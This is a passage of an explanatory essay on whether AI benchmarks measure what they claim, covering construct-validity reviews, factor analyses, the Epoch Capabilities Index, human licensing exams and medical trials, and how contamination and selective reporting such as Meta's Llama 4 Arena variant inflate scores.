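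Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors intended, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Even an argument that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. About 35% compared the results with those of similar benchmarks, which is the minimum for checking convergent validity. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%.

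A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. It is therefore better evidence of academic researchers' habits than of how many benchmarks are invalid.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability being tested, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should state the limits of any material they reuse, including human exams, and prepare for items to leak into training data. They should also compare models statistically, study the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

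Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as their worked example. Its makers presented it as a probe of informal reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly loses marks. One remedy is to let the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program evaluates. Another is to record how much each problem depends on reading and how much on logic. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that its makers should have explained how far the results extend to logical reasoning.

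### Do differently named benchmarks rank models differently?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark according to what its makers said it measured. Seventeen were capability benchmarks, labelled reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation. The other 39 were safety benchmarks, with labels such as bias, privacy and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four whose required answer format distorted the results, leaving 48.

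If the labels are right, benchmarks with the same label should rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. Among safety benchmarks, pairs that shared the label bias, refusal or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly whatever their labels, except for summarisation. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, gave about the same rankings as knowledge benchmarks.

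A ranking hides which items each model got right, so Desai and colleagues also used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest form gives every model an ability θ and every item a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this equation once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the equation assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the average gain in AUC from using separate abilities.

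| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measures of separate abilities helps no more when one tests reasoning and the other knowledge than when both test reasoning. The method can detect some differences. The gain is by far the largest when a refusal benchmark, which rewards a model for declining harmful requests, is paired with an over-refusal benchmark, which penalises it for declining harmless ones. But that difference is easy to detect, because models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other. It is less certain that the method would detect a subtler difference, such as one between reasoning and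 knowledge.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared answer format added 0.275 to the correlation between two benchmarks, while a shared label added 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a language model marked the answers, a shared format added 0.526 and a shared label no longer helped. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore come from which answers the marking model tends to score highly.

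BBQ is called a benchmark for social bias, but that name is misleading because its accuracy score also depends on reasoning. One item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John out of prejudice, or because it reasons poorly and doesn't notice that the information is missing. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

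Desai and colleagues found a similar mismatch for DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, whose scores track knowledge. That result is weaker because they picked out DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing its correlations in the same data, whereas they suspected BBQ because of an earlier study.

All the benchmarks in the study consist of single questions with single answers, which a program or a language model can mark. Longer tasks, where a model has to use tools and recover from its own mistakes, might separate reasoning from knowledge. The models also got no worked examples before answering. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with published ones, but only three models appeared in both sets, too few for a meaningful rank correlation on any one benchmark. The main findings held separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, which is more reassuring.

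A more serious difficulty is that the models differ so much in overall strength. The smallest has half a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest open one has 685 billion. Imagine that every score is the sum of three independent parts: general strength, the particular ability, and the quirks of the particular benchmark. If their variances are G, A and E, then

correlation for the same ability = (G + A) / (G + A + E)

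correlation for different abilities = G / (G + A + E)

With G = 8 and A = E = 1, the correlations are 0.9 and 0.8, which are hard to tell apart. Among models of similar size and age, G might be only 1, and the correlations would then be 0.67 and 0.33. The two abilities are equally distinct in both cases. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general component, so their results don't establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same in a language model.

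### Separating general strength from particular abilities

Two other studies tried to remove it using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why many scores rise and fall together.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on different kinds of puzzle had an average correlation of 0.64. A standard factor analysis attributed 72% of their shared variation to one factor, which earlier researchers might have called general ability. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and parameter count accounted for 47% of the differences between models. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

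He then proposed a model that includes size explicitly:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

logit(score) = loading × ability + error

The logit stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. The loading is how strongly a puzzle depends on an ability. Of the five abilities in the full version, the three largest roughly match simple counting and parsing (41% of the shared variation), common-sense judgement (36%), and tracking a situation over several steps (14%).

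Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion caused by size. But he got almost identical factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, when he ran the same analysis with the logit but without size, so the general factor seems to have broken up mainly because of the change to the logit scale. All three new factors also still rise with size.

Kearns also tested whether his three abilities predict scores on a puzzle left out of the analysis. They did better than the main existing method on 12 of 19 puzzles, and the average squared error fell from 1.47 to 1.16. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single puzzle. Kearns makes a good case that size inflates correlations between benchmarks, but a much weaker one that the three abilities are real.

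In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether four benchmarks he calls economic, which imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools, measure anything that eight others miss. He fixed his criteria before the analysis. He took 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting, from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. His main tests used only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Because developers of the leading models rarely publish model sizes, he used release dates instead.

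The twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting every score for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just below his threshold of 15, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so its true size is very uncertain. Because later models are also better in many ways, the adjustment removes real progress along with anything spurious.

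Zhu's structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Under a standard rule, a factor counts only if it explains more variation than would be expected from random data of the same size. After the adjustment for date, only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks failed the test.

His predictive test gave a different result. He hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven, summarised either as a plain average or as three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the plain average predicted better.

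The results of the two tests can both be correct. With only 96 configurations, the structural rule keeps a second factor only if it is fairly strong, while the predictive test can detect a slight improvement. But using three factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks, on average by slightly more. The result is therefore evidence that the twelve benchmarks measure more than one thing, not that the economic ones measure something special. Zhu also left the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, whereas a stricter test would hide all four at once.

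### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Epoch AI makes practical use of the common factor. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, on the assumption that a single general capability drives all the scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary.

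The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose an older model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a newer one scores 50% on a hard benchmark, and a third scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one. If α is 0.1 for both benchmarks, the third model's results place the hard benchmark about 30 points above the easy one, so the newer model's ECI is also about 30 points higher than the older model's. In practice, many models link the tests, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

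Steepness determines which models a benchmark can distinguish. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to ARC, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks of the same estimated difficulty. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. WeirdML therefore distinguishes models of similar ability less sharply, but it remains informative over a wider range of ability.

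The index is useful for tracking progress after individual benchmarks have saturated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation uses no dates. Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt.

The main weakness of the Epoch Capabilities Index is that it assumes a single ability. A model that is excellent at programming but poor at reading images gets one score somewhere in between. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single difficulty rating fits both. It also cites an analysis in which Epoch AI found a second dimension among AI models alone and named it "Claudiness".

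For some purposes, the choice of index matters little. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, scored the models in its sample with the ECI, then repeated the work with Chatbot Arena ratings and an index from Artificial Analysis. Two of its main findings had the same direction on all three scales. Agreement on direction is a weak test, though, and the Artificial Analysis index covered only 55% of the papers.

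### Redundant labels or a sound ranking?

A sceptic could take the common factor in benchmark scores as a sign that most benchmarks measure much the same thing under different names. If reasoning, knowledge and comprehension benchmarks all rank models in a similar order, a developer's record scores on ten of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

A defender would reply that this repetition is what makes the general ranking trustworthy. Every benchmark has its own defects, and averaging many of them lets those defects cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k tests with a mean correlation of r:

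reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With Zhu's twelve benchmarks and r = 0.79, this comes to about 0.98, so replacing them with another dozen of the same sort would hardly change how the models rank on the average. Zhu also cites a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the order of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998) but noticeably changed the index itself.

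However, averaging doesn't remove defects that the benchmarks share. For example, a marking model may give higher scores to a certain style of answer, or a developer may have trained its model on test-like questions of every kind. Even with a reliability of 0.98, the general factor could partly reflect skill at taking tests, and only results from outside the benchmarks can show how much.

Benchmarks can show which model is more capable in general when the models differ widely in size or age. A model that scores far above one from two years earlier on a dozen benchmarks is very probably more capable, even if several of those benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are named after. But a benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures. Neither Desai and colleagues nor Zhu found that capability benchmarks form the separate groups their labels imply, and nearly half the articles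 that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence of validity. A lead on one "reasoning" benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons better than its rivals, since it may instead be stronger overall or better suited to the format.

Choosing between two models released in the same month is harder, because they may differ little in general strength. Their particular strengths then matter more, and an overall index averages these away. Separate benchmark scores are more useful, provided the buyer reads the test items and judges each score by the tasks they contain. A buyer who needs software written in Go should look for items in Go, whatever the benchmark is called.

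## Does passing an exam written for people show the same ability in an AI system?

A licensing exam has an advantage over most AI benchmarks because employers and regulators have long experience of what people who pass it can do. But that experience is only with people, and the exam tests only a small part of a profession. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, consists of 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two longer written tasks, and doesn't require candidates to interview a client or negotiate a settlement.

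The exam still works because its candidates have had similar training. Nearly all of them have been to law school, just as nearly everyone who sits a medical licensing exam has been to medical school and seen patients under supervision. This training teaches many untested skills along with the tested facts, so someone who knows the facts usually has the skills too. If 95% of the people who sit a medical exam can already take a competent patient history, an employer can be confident that a new doctor can do so, even though the exam never tested it. Much of what an employer can infer from a licence therefore depends on the requirements for sitting the exam, which an AI system has not met.

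### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call a test measurement-invariant across two populations if equal ability gives the same chance of each score in both:

P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, AI system)

Suppose a law graduate and a language model reason equally well about law, and each would score 80 with all the legal rules in front of them. On a closed-book exam, the graduate scores 65 because they have forgotten some rules, while the model still scores 80 because it absorbed them all in training. Anyone who interprets the model's 80 as they would a graduate's will overestimate its reasoning. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, makes this objection to a famous result discussed below, since the model in effect took the closed-book exam with the book open. The objection is weaker if the exam is also meant to measure knowledge of the rules,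 because recall is then part of the ability. If a model had memorised the actual exam questions, its score would be misleading whether the exam was meant to measure reasoning alone or knowledge as well.

Even a test that measures the same ability in people and AI systems covers only that ability. A model could know as much medicine as its score indicates and still be bad at questioning patients, because its training may not have developed both abilities together. *MentalHospital* (2026) found this kind of gap when it compared 12 language models with eight human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and choice of treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but lower for interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). On objective measures of clinical competence, the experts led the strongest specialised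 medical model by 37 percentage points. The experts scored only 1.22 for expressed empathy, against 2.16 for the best models, which may mean that this scale rewards sympathetic phrases more than good care.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The model scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain how it had calculated the top 10% figure.

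Martínez found that a score of 298 comes close to the 90th percentile on a chart from Illinois for the exam held in February. Most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers, who tend to score much lower. His estimates for other comparison groups are far less flattering:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
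|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

No official records exist for the last two groups, so Martínez modelled them. He assumed that scores follow a normal curve, took the average for first-time candidates from official data, and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. The percentile among those who passed is then

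(p − f) / (1 − f)

where p is the share of first-time candidates who scored below GPT-4 and f is the share who failed. With p at 62% and f at 31%, the result is 45%. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his tables give the 45th.) One exam performance can therefore put GPT-4 in the top tenth or slightly below the middle, and a claim that it outperforms lawyers requires the comparison with people who passed.

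The researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He confirmed their multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against their 75.7%, but found that the result depended on the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

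GPT-4's score on the written half is more doubtful. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed marking guide and practise on the same essays until their marks agree. The graders of GPT-4's essays were lawyers, but they reported no such guide or training. They compared the essays with sample answers from successful candidates in Maryland, and nobody knows what marks those answers had received. At first the graders also knew which essays were GPT-4's.

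None of this puts the pass in much doubt. The most common pass mark is 270, and GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 from its essays. Martínez estimates that about 96% of first-time candidates score higher than 112 on the essays. GPT-4 should have failed only if the graders marked its essays far too generously. Its ranking was much less certain, and neither the pass nor the ranking showed that it could practise law.

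### From medical knowledge to medical advice

Language models also do very well on medical licensing questions, and researchers have tested whether that knowledge helps a patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from Oxford, that asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what they would do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

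Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later had another copy of a language model play the patient.

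| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at deciding what to do. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high.

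The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least 30 percentage points. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions hardly better than chance.

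Some of the first loss came from what participants left out. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, although in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Two participants had the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage with a sudden, severe headache. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but left out the important detail that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o didn't ask about this and suggested resting in a dark room. The other added that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room.

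Doctors train to question patients about their history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases from just the referral letter and the patient's history. A licensing question supplies that history with the relevant symptoms already selected, so a model can answer it without being able to obtain the history from a patient.

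To test whether exam scores predict how well users do, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-style questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually beat the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly. Across scenarios, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. The trial shows that a model can pass comfortably while its users do badly. However, with only ten scenarios per model, it could have missed a moderate correlation, and three models are too few to show whether a better exam score makes for a better assistant.

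The simulated patients were a poor substitute for people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, while real users varied much more. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was also unrelated to that of real users.

### Newer models and better interviews

The trial's data date from 2024. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes OpenAI's reply that it has retired the model tested and that newer ones are significantly better at health questions. According to the company, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Ethan Goh of Stanford objects in the same report that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented case.

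One of the trial's co-authors, a general practitioner, says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Some evidence supports this. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care within a day or two for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models, including two versions of GPT-5, on 39,375 real cases from a Greek hospital. The best models matched the doctors' urgency rating in 61.7% of cases, though doctors' ratings are not always right. Both studies mainly test the models' judgement of urgency, which was already weak in the Oxford trial when the models worked alone. The studies provide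 less evidence on whether newer models are better at getting information from patients.

The best evidence on that point is from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom-checking agent built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four had instructions to interview the user before diagnosing, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions they chose themselves. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. The versions with standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

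These versions differed in their instructions, so the gain came from better use of the model's medical knowledge, not from added knowledge. A licensing exam wouldn't measure that difference, because its questions already include the information the model would otherwise need to ask for. Patients may not mind the extra questions. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), lay users valued a chatbot that asked for context first, even when this delayed its answer by several turns.

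The Google study does not show that the whole gap has closed, because it did not measure what participants concluded from the agent's list of five diagnoses. The Oxford trial found its larger loss of accuracy at that step. The Google study counted the agent as correct if the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them appeared anywhere in the list. The agent's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

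### Perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school pupils write full proofs for six new problems each year. Each proof is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind a Chinese social network, both claimed perfect scores for their AI systems on the 2026 problems. New problems largely rule out memorised answers if the developer runs the test promptly, but marking proofs leaves more room for error than marking multiple-choice answers, because a long proof can look complete and still contain a step that doesn't follow.

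At the International Mathematical Olympiad, official coordinators mark every contestant's proofs to a common scheme. A developer that marks its own system's work, or chooses who marks it, may unintentionally apply a looser standard. In 2025 the official coordinators marked the solutions from Google DeepMind's system, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its system's solutions. Both systems received 35 points.

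Who marks the proofs matters most when the claim is a perfect score. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of system: one solves all six problems, and the other solves five and writes a convincing but flawed proof for the sixth. If official coordinators would miss the flaw 5% of the time, a system they give a perfect score has a 95% chance of having solved all six. If the developer's markers would miss it 40% of the time, the chance falls to 71%. Either way, the system solved at least five very hard problems, which is most of the evidence the result provides about its mathematical ability. A developer can remove much of the doubt by publishing the proofs for other mathematicians to check.

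Official marking at the International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't mean that AI systems and contestants work under the same conditions. A contestant works alone for nine hours over two days, while a developer may run many attempts in parallel and submit the best. Choosing the best attempt doesn't make a correct proof less valid, but a contestant and a system that both score 42 points may have very different chances of solving the next problem at the first attempt.

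### What a pass does establish

A fairly marked pass shows that a system can do the tasks on the exam under test conditions. This ability can be valuable when a competent person supplies the skills the exam leaves out. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

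Better diagnoses on test cases may not lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% rise.

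Exams are also useful for revealing large differences between systems. Compared with first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 scored around the 2nd percentile on the bar exam and GPT-4 around the 62nd. Errors in the essay marks or a poor choice of comparison group cannot explain a gap that large, since the result rose from the 6th to the 79th percentile on the multiple-choice half alone.

A more recent comparison set three general-purpose models against two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* identifies the models as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that all three beat the clinical tools on US licensing questions, where the tools scored 89.6% and 88.4%. They also beat both tools on real queries from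 physicians and in open-ended medical conversations, where the tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. Exam scores correctly predicted which group would do better, but the gap between the groups was much smaller on the exam than in the conversations. The scores were less useful for choosing among the general models. Gemini led on the exam with 97.4%, but in the conversations it scored 79.3% and GPT scored 88.0%.

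## How can developers raise a score without raising capability?

A developer can train a model on the test itself or on close imitations of it, try many versions and publish the best, or report only the comparisons that its model wins. None of these requires bad intent. Test questions get into training data by accident, and every developer tries several versions of a model before choosing one to release.

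### Test items in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on text from much of the web, so copies of the items get in unless somebody filters them out. A model can then answer from memory, as some did with the SWE-bench fixes.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches enormous text collections for exact wording. Based on searches of one open collection of training data, it classed 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as contaminated, along with 16.2% of those in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor.

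These figures measure exposure, which may or may not change a score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and further training on fresh text reduced the gain. A few stray copies probably matter much less than repeated training on the test. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest tested had only 344 million parameters.

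*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure on tasks that no model could have seen before. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. For each model and programming language, one copy of the model learned the facts for half the tasks and a second copy learned the rest, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, and rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain. The effect could be quite different on a real benchmark, where a capable model would solve many items without having seen them.

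Contamination changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the results of 47 openly available models on the original and reworded versions of 3,691 items. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the reworded items. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

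The method can detect heavy contamination. Xiao and Cheng added a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test items, and it fell 17 places when scored on reworded items. The method missed models trained on the reworded items themselves, so Xiao and Cheng repeated the comparison with newly written items and still found a correlation of 0.972.

This is good evidence that contamination did not substantially change the order of those 47 models, which date from about 2024 or earlier. They also differ widely in ability, so a few points gained from contamination could hardly change their ranking. Two rival models released in the same month may be only a point or two apart, so a small difference in exposure could decide which ranks higher. Some differences are much larger, such as Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's apparent advantage of 16 points on GSM8K.

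### What a contamination claim has to establish

A developer can search its own training data for test items, but outsiders usually can't, so they look for traces in the model's behaviour. They can check whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to an item's exact wording, or whether it can reproduce a unique string that the benchmark's makers planted in the files. They can also hide an answer and ask the model to supply it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 supplied the hidden answer for 57% of MMLU items, well above chance. Xiao and Cheng warn that a determined developer can evade detection, and that later training by trial and error can hide the traces.

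A strong claim that a model memorised test answers needs more than one suspicious result. New test items of matching difficulty show how the model does when it can't remember the answer. Provenance records show whether the test items were available when the developer collected its training data, and ideally whether they were in it. If a program decides what counts as a memorised answer, someone has to check its decisions against human judgement.

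*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) shows how hard it is to meet these requirements. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the name of a software project and a bug description, but no code, and asked which files the accepted fix had changed, which should be easy for a model that remembers the fix. They paired each SWE-bench Verified task with a bug fix from the same project that was not in SWE-bench, matching them by date, description length and size of change, and discarded any pair in which either description revealed a changed file.

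Across the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 named a correct file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for that 10-point gap ran from −3 to +23 points (a standard error of about 6.6 points), so the result is inconclusive. The audit would have needed roughly 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret. Human reviewers had chosen the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clear descriptions, which could make the right file easier to guess. The comparison fixes were also public before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have memorised some of them, in which case the gap would understate the effect of memorisation.

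Yang and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce the key lines of each fix, and used a program to count the matches. They checked the program against human judgement and found that both matches it had counted for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were false positives, so they drew no conclusion from this second test.

The audit also checked whether answers in nine leaderboard configurations could have leaked through training, through searches during the test, or through the test software. It could not rule out any of these 27 possibilities but confirmed leaks in only four configurations, all through the software, so failing to rule out a leak is weak evidence that one occurred.

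### Close imitations of test items

Filters that remove only exact copies of test items from training data leave equivalent items behind. One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report that the published training data of the model Olmo 3 contains a function that does the same job with different code. A model that learns to write that function can solve the test item without having seen it.

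Researchers searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training, and a 1% sample of the earlier text, for passages resembling test items. They then had an AI model judge whether the closest matches were imitations. Every MBPP item had at least one imitation, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. The standard filters they tried, including methods that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, each removed at most 6.5% of the matching pairs.

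Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on imitations of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed imitations into the training data at 4 per 10,000 items, their estimate of the natural rate. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models still gained 10 to 11 points on unseen items. Training on texts that shared only the items' subject matter made almost no difference.

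Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the gain on unseen items mostly didn't come from better reasoning, because scores on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, stayed flat. That evidence is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a test that hard could easily miss a real improvement. They also found no imitations of MuSR in Olmo 3's actual training data, so the experiment shows what imitations can do at a realistic rate, not how much they raised any published score.

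Outsiders can rarely search training data for imitations of test questions because few developers publish it. They can instead give the model a second test of the same ability in a different form. If a developer's model leads its competitors by 10 points on a famous benchmark but has no lead on an obscure one of similar difficulty, buyers should discount the 10-point lead.

### Many variants and one published score

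In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the second-place rank of one of them, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the ranked model was an "experimental chat version", which wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. Nobody could download that version. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the leaderboard's operators tested it, though the 30-place gap exaggerates the difference in quality because scores on the leaderboard are close together.

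In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operators, then called LMArena, said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they promised to update their rules. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. Meta had labelled the model experimental but did not indicate that the result didn't apply to the freely available one.

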